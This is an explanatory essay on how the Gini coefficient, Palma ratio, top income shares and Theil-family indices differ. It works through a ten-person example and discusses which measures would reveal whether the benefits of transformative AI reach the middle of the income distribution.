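# Choosing inequality measures to track whether the benefits of transformative AI are broadly shared

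## What is measured, and what is asked of an inequality measure

An inequality measure is a formula that turns a distribution of income or wealth into a single number. Economists use these numbers to compare countries, to follow one country over time, and to work out how a tax or a new technology changed the gap between rich and poor. The best known is the Gini coefficient. Others in common use are the Theil and Atkinson indices, the Palma ratio and the share of income that goes to the richest 1%. On the same data, one measure can rise while another falls.

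If artificial intelligence raises output greatly over the next few decades, average income won't show whether the benefits were broadly shared, because it rises by the same amount whether the extra money goes to everybody or to one person. More careful choices of measure can still lead to different conclusions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and several other groups for forecasts of the US economy. The median economist expected the richest 10% of households to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023, and 80% if AI progress is rapid. (The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title.) Yet economists also expected the median household's real income to keep rising, and to rise more with faster AI progress.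 Both forecasts could come true, in which case someone tracking median income would conclude that the benefits reached the middle, while someone tracking the wealth share would conclude that they were concentrated at the top.

### Why income might move from work to capital

The question matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate most or all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. Many economists expect such a technology to change how national income is divided between the labor share, which goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital.

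*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Output needs both physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and instructions G that tell the capital what to do. The instructions can come from human cognitive work H, from AI, or from a mix, and wages depend on how H and AI combine inside G. While people must still do some essential part of every job, AI is a tool and human work stays scarce, so workers keep a stable share of income and the share paid for AI services shrinks toward zero. Once AI can do every essential task by itself, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost. The labor share then falls steeply, because the supply of AI can multiply and the supply of human brains can't. Hardware becomes the scarce ingredient, and the share of income paid to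 its owners climbs toward 100%.

The collapse depends on whether AI can substitute for people in essential tasks, so someone who thinks those tasks will always need a person should not expect it. The model also leaves out people's preferences, such as wanting human teachers or nurses.

A falling labor share also doesn't have to mean falling wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. If the actual labor share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the average wage. An average can hide losses for some workers, though. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), once AI's productivity passes a threshold, workers it can replace earn less in absolute terms while total output grows, and workers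 whose skills complement AI earn more.

Labor's share of income in US nonfarm business fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts it at a record low of 52.8% a quarter later. Most of the decline came before AI. Reuters reports that the share held roughly steady between 60% and 65% until early this century. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far also predate AI.

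The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to work rather than ownership. It is a useful early signal, but it doesn't measure inequality between people because it doesn't show which households earn the labor income and which own the capital. When the labor share falls, the gap between households widens because a small minority owns most of the capital.

### Income of what kind, and whose

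One has to choose what to measure before choosing a formula. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality*, an article in an online reference work on labor economics, distinguishes several quantities that people conflate in everyday talk.

Wages are what employers pay for work. Market income adds income from property, such as dividends, interest and rent. Disposable income is market income minus taxes plus government pensions and benefits. Consumption is what people spend. These are all flows over a period, whereas wealth is the stock of everything a person owns at one moment, including housing, shares and savings. A person can have substantial wealth and hardly any earnings, as a retired teacher with a paid-off house might.

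The choice of what to measure can determine whether the benefits of AI appear broadly shared. If shares in AI companies tripled in price, wealth inequality would jump at once. Market income would change only when the companies paid dividends or, in statistics that count capital gains, when owners sold. Wages might not change at all. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone a basic income, inequality of disposable income could fall while inequality of market income stayed about the same, and a critic and a defender of the policy could each cite an official series.

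Consumption arguably matters more than income because it is closer to how people live. It is usually more equal than income because people save and borrow to get through a bad year. Rich countries have good income data, often from tax records, but for the poorest countries the World Bank mostly relies on data on household spending, because many people there grow their own food or work for themselves and have no payslip.

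Wealth is far more unequal than income. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, reports in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that the top fifth of US households earned 52% of all income in 2024 and the bottom fifth 3%, while the bottom half hold less than 3% of the wealth. Barr uses the Federal Reserve's accounts, which put the top tenth's share of wealth at 59%, compared with 71.2% in the series that Karger and colleagues used. Both figures measure the same thing in the same country, at most a few years apart, yet the 12-point gap between them is larger than the whole increase that economists forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Switching data sources partway through the AI transition could therefore create or hide a change that large.

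Measured inequality also depends on whether the unit is the household or the individual. People share income within households, so inequality between households is usually lower than inequality between individual earners. Larger households need more money, but not in proportion to their size, since four people can share one kitchen. Statisticians therefore divide household income by a number of "equivalent adults". The most common rule sets this number to the square root of household size. The European Union's statistical office counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. For a couple with two children and a disposable income of 100, the first rule gives 50 per equivalent adult and the second gives 47.6, while dividing by the number of people gives 25.

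With this adjustment, household inequality still grows if well-paid people increasingly marry each other, even when no one's pay has changed.

### Ten incomes and their Lorenz curve

The examples from here on use a society of ten people, small enough to check by hand, with incomes of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 30 and 80. The total is 200 and the mean, μ, is 20. Only two of the ten earn more than the mean, and real income distributions are similarly skewed.

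The Lorenz curve shows the share of total income received by the poorest p per cent, for every p. We draw it by ordering people from poorest to richest, keeping a running total of their incomes, and dividing each running total by total income.

| Poorest part of the population | Their combined income | Their share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2% |
| 20% | 10 | 5% |
| 30% | 18 | 9% |
| 40% | 28 | 14% |
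| 50% | 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 54 | 27% |
| 70% | 70 | 35% |
| 80% | 90 | 45% |
| 90% | 120 | 60% |
| 100% | 200 | 100% |

If all ten people earned 20, the poorest 10% would have 10% of the income, the poorest 20% would have 20%, and so on, so the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The actual curve sags below that line, and it sags further when incomes are more unequal. Here the poorest half gets a fifth of the income, and the richest person gets 40%.

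### Four requirements

Many formulas could turn ten incomes into one number, but most would be useless as measures of inequality. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, sets out the conditions that economists usually impose on these measures, four of which are basic.

1. Anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which income. If the person with 80 and the person with 4 trade places, inequality is the same as before.
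2. Population replication: copying the whole society changes nothing. Twenty people, two with each of the ten incomes, are exactly as unequal as the original ten.
3. Scale invariance: multiplying every income by the same number changes nothing. With incomes of 8, 12, 16 and so on up to 160, inequality is what it was.
4. The principle of transfers: moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their order, lowers inequality. If the person with 80 gives 1 to the person with 4, leaving 79 and 5, the measure must fall.

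An inequality measure that satisfies anonymity can miss harm that AI does to particular groups, because it describes the gaps between income positions but not who moved from one position to another. If AI ruins the market for translators and raises demand for electricians until the two groups have swapped incomes, every such measure is unchanged, although the translators have lost their livelihood.

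Martin and Gray objected to the replication rule in 1971. If two groups of five, each with one person who owns everything, are merged, two of the ten people own half each. They argued that the merged group must be less unequal than either original group, because its inequality could still rise if one person took everything, while the original groups were already at their maximum. Schwartz and Winship reply in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that one person owning everything among a thousand is much more extreme than one person owning everything among five, so the two maximums shouldn't count as equal. Their reply seems right, and the dispute hardly affects the numbers for whole countries.

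Scale invariance is the most contested requirement, because doubling every income also doubles the absolute income gap between rich and poor. A formula must satisfy the principle of transfers to count as a measure of inequality.

### When every measure agrees, and when the choice decides

The four requirements don't pick out one formula. The British economist Anthony Atkinson showed how far they go without one. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, took two distributions with the same mean and asked when their ranking would be the same whatever the details of one's view of social welfare, provided that the view favors transfers from rich to poor. The answer is that this happens if, and only if, the two Lorenz curves do not cross. (Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, which Atkinson learned of only after a journal had accepted the paper.)

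When the richest person in the small society gives 1 unit to the poorest, the share of the poorest tenth rises from 2% to 2.5%, and that of the poorest fifth from 5% to 5.5%. Every later point on the curve up to 90% also rises by half a percentage point, so the transfer raises the curve without lowering it anywhere. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) explains that Atkinson proved the converse. Whenever one curve lies above another, which economists call Lorenz dominance, a series of transfers from richer to poorer people leads from the lower curve to the upper. Each transfer reduces every measure that meets the fourth requirement, so all such measures agree that the upper curve is more equal.

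Scale invariance removes the restriction to equal means, which matters because AI is supposed to make the mean grow. Anyone who accepts scale invariance can shrink the richer society's incomes proportionally until the means match and then compare the curves.

The United States between 1974 and 2004 is a clear case of rising inequality. In Cowell's figures, average income grew by 10.1% in the bottom fifth of households and by 58.6% in the top fifth, and the 2004 Lorenz curve lies below the 1974 curve all the way along. The Gini coefficient, which is half the average gap between two randomly chosen incomes, divided by the mean, rose from 0.395 to 0.466, and the Theil index rose from 0.267 to 0.406. Atkinson's index also rose at each of the four settings Cowell tried.

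But curves often cross. Suppose the ten incomes change to 2, 4, 8, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 34 and 70. The total is still 200. The richest person has lost 10, the two poorest have lost 2 each, and the fourth to ninth poorest have gained.

| Poorest part of the population | Share of income before | Share of income after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 9% | 7% |
| 40% | 14% | 13% |
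| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 28% |
| 70% | 35% | 37% |
| 80% | 45% | 48% |
| 90% | 60% | 65% |

The new curve runs below the old one up to the middle and above it from there on. The Gini coefficient falls slightly, from 0.466 to 0.456, but the mean log deviation, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the mean to the geometric mean, rises from 0.372 to 0.415. Both measures satisfy all four requirements. They move in opposite directions because the mean log deviation gives a great deal of weight to the losses of the two poorest people, while the Gini gives those losses less weight than the narrowing above them.

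In the late 1970s, Schwartz and Winship examined Simon Kuznets's data on incomes in twelve countries around 1950 and found that the Lorenz curves crossed in 50 of the 66 pairs of countries. By the Gini coefficient, India ranked eleventh and Sweden fourth; by the standard deviation of the logarithm of income, India ranked third and Sweden eleventh. This comparison is slightly unfair because a transfer between two very rich people can move the second measure in the wrong direction, which violates the fourth requirement. The Gini and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) make a fairer comparison because both meet all four requirements. They disagreed on 10 of the 66 pairs, so crossing curves make disagreement between these two measures possible but not certain.

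IZA World of Labor finds that the usual inequality measures mostly agree in comparisons between countries but are more likely to disagree about changes within one country over time. In US survey data on household incomes, the Gini coefficient rose steadily from the end of the 1960s to the early 2000s, while the variance of log income, which is closely related to the measure that changed the ranking of India and Sweden, peaked around 1994 and then declined. This disagreement matters for tracking AI's benefits, which mostly involves measuring change over time.

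Some crossings can be settled without choosing a formula. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008, written in 1973) uses a stricter test called third-order stochastic dominance, which in effect adds the judgment that a transfer of a given size matters more among the poor than among the rich. The test doesn't settle the crossing above, because the first society is better for its poorest members but has the larger variance, and the test requires that the society that is better for its poorest members not have the larger variance.

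The Italian statistician Corrado Gini insisted in 1921 that the Italian methods estimated the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. Atkinson replied half a century later that every measure of income inequality rests on some idea of social welfare, whether or not its user notices. In the ten-person example, anyone who reports that inequality fell has judged that taking 10 from the richest person and spreading it through the middle outweighs taking 2 from someone who had 4.

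## The Gini coefficient, top shares and the Palma ratio

The Gini coefficient, the top shares and the Palma ratio can all be calculated from the Lorenz curve. L(p) is the height of the curve at the fraction p of the population. In the ten-person society, L(0.4) is 0.14 and L(0.9) is 0.60.

The poorest 90% receive a share of L(0.9), so the top 10% share is 1 − L(0.9), or 40%. The Palma ratio divides that share by the share of the poorest 40%, which gives 0.40 / 0.14 = 2.86. These measures use only one or two points on the curve, while the Gini coefficient uses the whole curve. It equals twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. We can find the area under the curve by dividing it into ten vertical strips, each 0.1 wide, and multiplying each strip's width by the average height of its two edges. The ten average heights add up to 2.67, so the area is 0.267 and the Gini is 1 − 2 × 0.267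 = 0.466.

The definition by pairs gives the same number. The average gap between two of the ten people drawn at random (allowing the same person twice) is 18.64, and dividing that by twice the mean, or 40, gives 0.466. *Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) sets out both forms.

| Measure | Formula | Ten-person society |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | twice the area between L(p) and the diagonal | 0.466 |
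| Top 10% share | 1 − L(0.9) | 40% |
| Palma ratio | (1 − L(0.9)) / L(0.4) | 2.86 |
| p90/p10 | slope of L at 0.9 / slope of L at 0.1 | 7.5 |

The last row is a percentile ratio, which compares two people's incomes instead of two groups' shares. It equals the ratio of the Lorenz curve's slopes at those two people, because the slope at any point is that person's income divided by the mean. Here the person at the 90th percentile has 30 and the person at the 10th has 4, so p90/p10 is 7.5. This is the product of p90/p50, which is 2.5, and p50/p10, which is 3, since the median person has 12. For disposable household income in the United States, IZA World of Labor gives a p90/p10 of 6.3, with a wider gap in the lower half than in the upper half. In India and South Africa, the upper gap is wider. If the income of the richest of the ten people rose from 80 to 8,000, p90/p10 would still be 7.5, so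 it's of little use for tracking incomes at the very top.

No single number can fully describe an income distribution, as an example from IZA World of Labor shows. In one economy, half the people have nothing and the other half share all the income equally. In another, three quarters of the people split a quarter of the income equally, and the remaining quarter split the rest equally. Both have a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The top 10% share is 20% in the first economy and 30% in the second, so the second is more unequal by that measure. The Palma ratio reverses the ranking, because it is 2.25 in the second economy and infinite in the first, where the poorest 40% have no income.

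### Why transfers near the middle move the Gini most

Number the people from 1 for the poorest to n for the richest, and let x_i be the income of person i. The Gini can then be written as

G = 2 × (1·x_1 + 2·x_2 + … + n·x_n) / (n²μ) − (n + 1)/n.

For the ten incomes, the sum in brackets is 1,566, and the formula gives 1.566 − 1.1 = 0.466. Because the formula multiplies each income by its owner's rank, transferring one unit from the person at rank j to the person at rank i lowers the Gini by 2(j − i)/(n²μ), which is (j − i)/1,000 in this society. The reduction depends on the difference in rank between the two people, regardless of the difference in their incomes. For example, the people with 80 and 30 are one place apart, so transferring one unit from the richer to the poorer lowers the Gini by 0.001. The same transfer from the person with 16 to the person with 10 lowers it by 0.003 because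 they are three places apart, although their incomes differ by only 6 rather than 50.

The effect on the Gini of moving a dollar from one household to another depends on how many people rank between them. In a real country most people's incomes lie close together, around or below the mean, so many people rank between a household on $80,000 and one on $60,000, while hardly anyone ranks between a household on $1,080,000 and one on $1,060,000. A dollar moved between the first two therefore changes the Gini far more than a dollar moved between the second two. This is what economists mean when they call the Gini most sensitive to the middle. A dollar moved from the richest person to the poorest still lowers the Gini more than any other, because everyone else ranks between them.

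The weights depend on how the population happens to be spread out, and few people would choose them deliberately. (They also have the odd consequence, which comes up again with the Theil family, that a raise for a fairly rich person can lower the Gini.)

### How a rising top share enters the Gini

Since the Gini gives so little weight to transfers among the rich, one might expect it to miss a boom at the top. In fact it can rise a lot when the top 1% pull away from everyone else. Alvaredo (2010), in *A Note on the Relationship between Top Income Shares and the Gini*, proved a formula that Atkinson had stated a few years earlier. Suppose a group too small to see on the horizontal axis gets a share S of all income, and let G* be the Gini coefficient among everyone else. The Lorenz curve for the whole population is then the curve for everyone else, shrunk by the factor 1 − S, with a vertical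 jump at the right-hand edge. Shrinking the curve shrinks the area under it in proportion, so 1 − G = (1 − S)(1 − G*), which rearranges to

G ≈ S + (1 − S)G*.

Alvaredo applied this to the United States, taking the top 1% share from tax records and G* from the government's household survey. In 1976 the top 1% had 8.9% of income, including capital gains, and G* was 0.482, so G was 0.089 + 0.911 × 0.482 = 0.528. By 2006 the top share was 22.8% and G* was 0.540, so G was 0.645, a rise of 11.7 points on a scale of 100. In the survey alone, which captures top incomes poorly, the Gini rose by 6.2 points. If G* had stayed at its 1976 level, the growth of the top share would have raised G to 0.600, so about 7.2 of the 11.7 points came from the top 1%.

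The approximation works only for a tiny group. The exact formula for a group that makes up a fraction P of the population, with a Gini of G** among its own members, is

G = G**·P·S + G*(1 − P)(1 − S) + S − P.

In the ten-person society the top group is one person, so P is 0.1, S is 0.4 and G** is zero. The Gini among the other nine is 0.307. The exact formula gives the correct Gini, 0.307 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.466, while the approximation gives 0.584, which is far too high. For the top 1% of Americans, the approximation overstates the Gini by only about one point in either year, and it gives practically the same rise between the two years as the exact formula.

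Under the formula, each extra percentage point of income share for the top 1% adds 1 − G* points to the Gini if the distribution among the rest doesn't change. With G* at 0.5, that is half a point. The Gini can also stay flat while the top share rises. If the top 1% doubled their share from 10% to 20% while G* fell from 0.45 to 0.38, the Gini would stay at about 0.50. An AI boom that enriched a few owners and narrowed pay gaps among everyone else could have this effect.

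*When Inequality Increases and Decreases at the Same Time* (Fix, 2020) compared the Gini with the top 1% share since 1980 and found that they usually moved together, but that in Colombia, Ireland, France, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea the Gini fell while the top 1% share rose. Fix concludes that inequality in these countries moved from the bottom of the distribution to the top. That may be right, but the Ginis and the top shares came from different databases, and surveys that miss the rich would produce the same pattern. In Argentina, the survey Gini fell from 51.1 to 50.9 between 2001 and 2003, while Alvaredo's corrected Gini, which adds the top 1% from tax records, rose from 57.4 to 59.2.

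Wealth data provide a clearer case because both measures come from a single database. Han and colleagues found that since 2010 the Gini coefficient of wealth has been about the same in China, Canada and the United Kingdom, although the richest 1% and the richest 10% both hold a larger share in China. For the Ginis to match, wealth must be more evenly spread lower down in China. They propose drawing ten people instead of two, taking the gap between the richest and the poorest, and dividing it by ten times the mean. A larger draw is more likely to include somebody very rich, so this index gives more weight to the top. By this measure, wealth inequality in China has overtaken that in both Canada and the United Kingdom.

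Top shares avoid the problem by measuring only the share of income that goes to the top. In *Top Incomes in the Long Run of History*, Atkinson, Piketty and Saez (2011) built such series from tax records for more than twenty countries, some reaching back over a century, and used them to work out who received economic growth. Average real income per American family grew by 1.2% a year from 1976 to 2007, but for the bottom 99% it grew by only 0.6%, because the top 1% captured 58% of the growth. From 1975 to 2006, average income grew by 32.2% in the United States and 27.1% in France. Excluding the top 1% in each country, it grew by 17.9% in the United States and 26.4% in France. The same calculation could show whether the gains from an AI boom reach most people.

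Top shares also tend to agree with broader measures. In *How Closely Do Top Income Shares Track Other Measures of Inequality?*, Leigh found a strong relationship between top shares and the Gini and similar measures across 13 rich countries.

### Palma's stable middle

The Palma ratio takes its name from the Cambridge economist José Gabriel Palma, who noticed that the five tenths of the population from the fifth to the ninth, counting from the poorest, receive about half of national income in most countries. In Palma, in *Homogeneous middles vs. heterogeneous tails, and the end of the 'Inverted-U'*

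One political explanation is that the middle and upper-middle groups have won what amount to "property rights" over half of national income, leaving the rich and the poor to contend for the other half. Schoolteachers, junior civil servants, skilled workers and middle managers are typical of the middle group. In the ten-person society, this group is the five people with incomes of 12, 14, 16, 20 and 30, who get 46% of the total.

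If the middle 50% always received exactly half of all income, the top 10% and bottom 40% would split the other half. The Palma ratio would then determine both of their shares, so leaving out the middle would lose nothing. A ratio of 3, for example, could only mean 37.5% for the top 10% and 12.5% for the bottom 40%.

Cobham and Sumner (2013), in *Is It All About the Tails?*, used this to argue for the Palma ratio as a policy measure. They argued that a measure for governments should make its value judgments explicit, be meaningful to the public and suggest a policy response. They also found that taxes and benefits mostly leave the share of the middle 50% unchanged. In the United Kingdom in 2010–11, taxes, benefits and public services raised the share of the bottom 40% from 11% to 23% and cut that of the top 10% from 33% to 24%, while the middle's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The Palma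 ratio fell from 3.13 to 1.07.

Cobham and Sumner found that the formula 0.419 + 0.581t − 1.195b predicted the Gini almost perfectly across 826 World Bank surveys, where t is the income share of the top 10% and b is that of the bottom 40%. They presented this to an audience as a quiz, asking who would choose the more complicated measure if the Gini and the Palma ratio both depend on the same two shares.

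This fit is partly due to geometry. If everyone within each of the three groups had the same income, the Lorenz curve would consist of three straight lines, and the Gini would equal 0.3 + 0.6t − 0.9b. Inequality within the groups raises the Gini above this value, but usually not by much. The World Bank also calculated its Ginis from smooth curves fitted to grouped data, and Cobham and Sumner acknowledge that this may have improved the fit. The fit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nothing important happens in the middle of the distribution.

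The same geometry explains why the Gini changes so little in very unequal societies. If the middle's share stays at half of income, raising the Palma ratio from 1 to 5 raises this simplified Gini from 0.225 to 0.475, but raising the ratio from 5 to 10 raises the Gini only to 0.532.

### How stable the middle is

Cobham, Schlogl and Sumner (2015), in *Inequality and the Tails*, tested Palma's proposition on 141 countries, using surveys from around 1990 and 2012. The middle's share averaged 52%, and almost nine in ten observations lay between 45% and 56%. It was also the most stable share, with a coefficient of variation of 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the top 10% and 0.27 for the bottom 40%. All three coefficients had fallen since 1990. They concluded that the proposition held and was getting stronger.

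However, the coefficient of variation makes the middle's share look more stable relative to the other shares, because it divides the standard deviation by the average share, which is largest for the middle. The top 10% averaged about 31% of income and the bottom 40% about 18%, leaving about half for the middle. Multiplying each coefficient by the average share gives standard deviations of roughly 4 percentage points for the middle, 5 for the bottom and 8 for the top, so the middle's share varied much less than the top's but only a little less than the bottom's. The middle's share also tended to fall when the top's rose, and changes in the top 10% share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the middle's changes.

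Hazledine (2014), in *Does the Centre Hold?*, had already tested this claim and found that it did not hold. Palma replied that the claim was only that the middle's share is relatively stable, not that it is fixed. Both can be right, but relative stability is not enough to justify a measure that leaves out the middle half of the population.

The largest recent test goes against Palma's choice of groups. Corvalan (2025), in *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class*, used the World Inequality Database, which combines surveys with tax records and national accounts, for 215 countries from 1980 to 2023. Corvalan measured how the income share of every possible band of the population changed with the Gini. The share of Palma's middle fell as inequality rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The half of the population whose share didn't change with the Gini ran from the 48th to the 98th percentile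 in 1980, 2000 and 2020. So half the population does seem to have a steady share, but that half includes most of Palma's top 10% and excludes people just below the median.

In rich countries the middle's share of income has been falling for decades. Cobham and Sumner, who wrote mainly about developing countries, note that the British middle's share fell from 56.6% in 1977 to 52.9% in 2010–11. In the United States the share of the middle three fifths of families, a slightly different group, fell from 53.2% in 1968 to 45.7% in 2011.

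The middle's share can fall without people in the middle becoming poorer. In *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper-Middle Class*, Rose and Winship (2026) defined classes by fixed income levels and found that the upper-middle class grew from 10% of American families in 1979 to 31% in 2024. By their definition, the core middle class shrank because families moved up.

### What the ratios leave out

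Suppose the person with 30 gives 8 to the person with 12, leaving them with 22 and 20. The Gini falls from 0.466 to 0.444, but the Palma ratio stays at 2.86 because both people are in the middle group. Cobham and colleagues accept that the Palma ratio fails the principle of transfers in this way, and give the example of a transfer from the 89th percentile to the 41st. The ratio also stays the same after transfers within the bottom 40% or within the top 10%. If the founders of AI companies gained exactly what well-paid lawyers and doctors lost, neither the Palma ratio nor the top 10% share would change, though the top 1% share would.

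Top shares leave out even more. If the poorest of the ten people lost their entire income of 4 units to the person with 30, the top 10% share would still be 40%, while the Gini would rise to 0.498 and the Palma ratio to 3.33. Atkinson and colleagues say that their series provide no information about inequality elsewhere in the distribution.

The economist Branko Milanovic objects to the Palma ratio mainly because it rests on a regularity that could end. In *Why I am still not excited by the Palma index* (2015), he points out that Alice Krozer had found that the stable band extends to the 95th percentile and had redefined the ratio to match. If the band can move, the formula has to change too, and people will argue endlessly about where the cutoffs belong. Cobham and colleagues answer that the choice of lower group hardly matters, since most versions with the top 10% in the numerator are closely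 correlated, and that the Palma ratio is best understood as a measure of concentration rather than overall inequality.

Milanovic had also raised a specific case with Cobham and Sumner. If the bottom gains a little and the top gains more, both at the expense of the middle, the Palma ratio rises even though the poor are better off. They replied in *Palma vs Gini* (2013), a post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, that this was rare. Among 76 countries, it had happened only in Burundi, where neither measure moved much. They added two cases in which they thought the Gini was plainly wrong, Moldova and Mexico, where it fell while the Palma ratio rose sharply. The post has Mexico's ratio rising from 0.80 to 2.81. But their own paper from later that year puts Mexico's ratio above 3.39 in 1990 and Moldova's above 1.33, compared with 0.81 in the post, so both cases look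 like data errors.

The United Kingdom is a better example of real disagreement between the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio. Cobham and colleagues show that both rose sharply from the late 1970s to the late 1990s, but then the Gini stayed roughly level until 2010 while the Palma ratio fell.

### Office work and the stable middle

Palma's list of typical middle earners includes many office workers, such as civil servants, young professionals and middle managers. They spend much of the day reading, writing, calculating and passing on information, and AI systems built on language and data can do a growing share of this. Earlier machines often replaced manual work. If AI instead lowers the pay of office workers, the losses will fall on the group that the Palma ratio leaves out.

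Milanovic explains the middle's stable income share by noting that the average income usually falls in the seventh decile of the population. Unless something radical happens, incomes there grow at about the same rate as the average, so that decile's share stays constant, and the same roughly holds for neighboring deciles. AI could change this by moving income from wages to capital, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues. The average would then rise with profits that few people in the middle receive, and the middle's share would fall even if its pay did not.

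The ten-person society shows how this could escape notice. Suppose AI takes over part of the work of the five people in the middle, and their incomes fall by 13.5 in total, to 11.5, 12, 13.5, 15.5 and 26. Of this, 10 goes to the richest person, who owns shares in the companies that use the AI, and 3.5 to the four poorest, whose cleaning and care work is now in greater demand. The four poorest now have 4.5, 6.75, 9 and 11.25, and the richest has 90.

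| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bottom 40% | 14% | 15.8% |
| Share of the middle 50% | 46% | 39.3% |
| Share of the top 10% | 40% | 45% |
| Palma ratio | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.466 | 0.472 |
| p90/p10 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

Everyone in the middle is worse off, yet the Palma ratio is unchanged, the Gini has barely risen and p90/p10 suggests a more equal society. Only the top share clearly signals a change, and it doesn't show who became worse off.

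I chose these numbers so that the Palma ratio would not change. If the bottom 40% had gained nothing and the top had taken all 13.5, the ratio would have risen to 3.34. Cobham and Sumner found that in past data the ratio tended to rise when the middle's share fell. The ratio can miss the middle's loss when both the top and the bottom gain. Such changes have been rare so far, but automating desk work could plausibly cause one, though AI might also raise office workers' pay where it makes them more productive without replacing them.

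### The case for simple ratios

Defenders of the Palma ratio can accept most of this and still prefer it. A Gini of 0.466 means little to most voters, but anyone can understand that the richest tenth receive 2.86 times as much as the poorest 40% combined. The ratio also makes the policy options clearer, because governments can lower it by taxing the richest tenth and raising benefits for the poorest 40%. The OECD, the United Nations Development Programme and the UK's statistical office already publish it, and Michael Doyle and Joseph Stiglitz proposed that countries aim for a ratio of 1 by 2030.

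Even so, the Palma ratio is easy to misread. Full equality gives 0.25, not 1. A ratio of 1 means that the top tenth receive as much income as the bottom four tenths, so the average person in the top group has four times the income of the average person in the bottom group. The ratio also has no upper limit, which, as *A simple method for measuring inequality* (2021) points out, makes values hard to compare between countries. The problem is severe for wealth. By the Federal Reserve figures that Barr cites, the top tenth of US households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half less than 3%, so the Palma ratio of wealth must be above 24, and a small increase in the debts of poor households could raise it much further.

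A statistical office that has the two shares needed for the Palma ratio can get the middle's share by subtraction. It could publish all three shares, which would be no harder to understand than the ratio and, in the example above, would show the middle's share falling from 46% to 39%.

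## The Theil and Atkinson families

The Gini coefficient weights each income by its rank, and top shares and the Palma ratio depend on one or two income groups. Someone who cares most about the very poor, or about concentration among the very rich, can't adjust these measures to reflect that. The generalized entropy family and the Atkinson index each have a parameter for this.

### The entropy formula

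Let r be a person's income divided by the mean, so that in the ten-person society the person with 30 has r = 1.5. The generalized entropy index with parameter α is

GE(α) = (average of r^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)).

If everyone has the mean income, every r is 1 and the index is 0. Inequality raises the average of r^α above 1, or lowers it below 1 if α is between 0 and 1. The divisor is also negative in that range, so the index is positive whenever incomes are unequal.

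At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula gives 0/0, so economists use the limits instead. For α close to 0, r^α is approximately 1 + α ln r, so the index approaches minus the average of ln r, which is the mean log deviation (MLD). For α close to 1, r^α is approximately r + (α − 1) r ln r. The average of r is always 1, so the index approaches the average of r ln r. This is the Theil index, which the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil adapted from information theory in 1967.

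| Income | r | −ln r (for the MLD) | r ln r (for the Theil index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.609 | −0.322 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.204 | −0.361 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.916 | −0.367 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.347 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.511 | −0.306 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.357 | −0.250 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.223 | −0.179 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.608 |
| 80 | 4.0 | −1.386 | 5.545 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.372 | 0.402 |

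The richest person's entry accounts for most of the Theil index. Their entry in the MLD column is negative, but their income raises the mean, which increases the entries of everyone below the mean.

The parameter determines which transfers change the index most. The next table shows the percentage by which each of three one-unit transfers lowers each index. The index with α = 2 is half the squared coefficient of variation.

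| Transfer of one unit | GE(−1) | MLD (α = 0) | Theil (α = 1) | GE(2) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the person with 80 to the person with 30 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| From the person with 16 to the person with 10 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| From the person with 6 to the person with 4 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

With α = 2, the effect of a small transfer depends on the difference between the two incomes. With the Theil index it depends on their ratio, so moving a dollar from someone with $80,000 to someone with $40,000 has the same effect as moving it from someone with $20,000 to someone with $10,000. With the MLD it depends on the difference between the reciprocals of the incomes, which is large only if one of the incomes is small.

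The Theil index can't exceed ln n, its value when one person out of n has everything. The MLD has no upper limit and becomes infinite if anyone has an income of zero, which makes it unusable for wealth data without adjustment. Every index in the family is additively decomposable, meaning that total inequality equals a weighted sum of inequality within groups plus inequality between the groups' means. This decomposition generally doesn't hold for the Gini.

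### Atkinson's equivalent income

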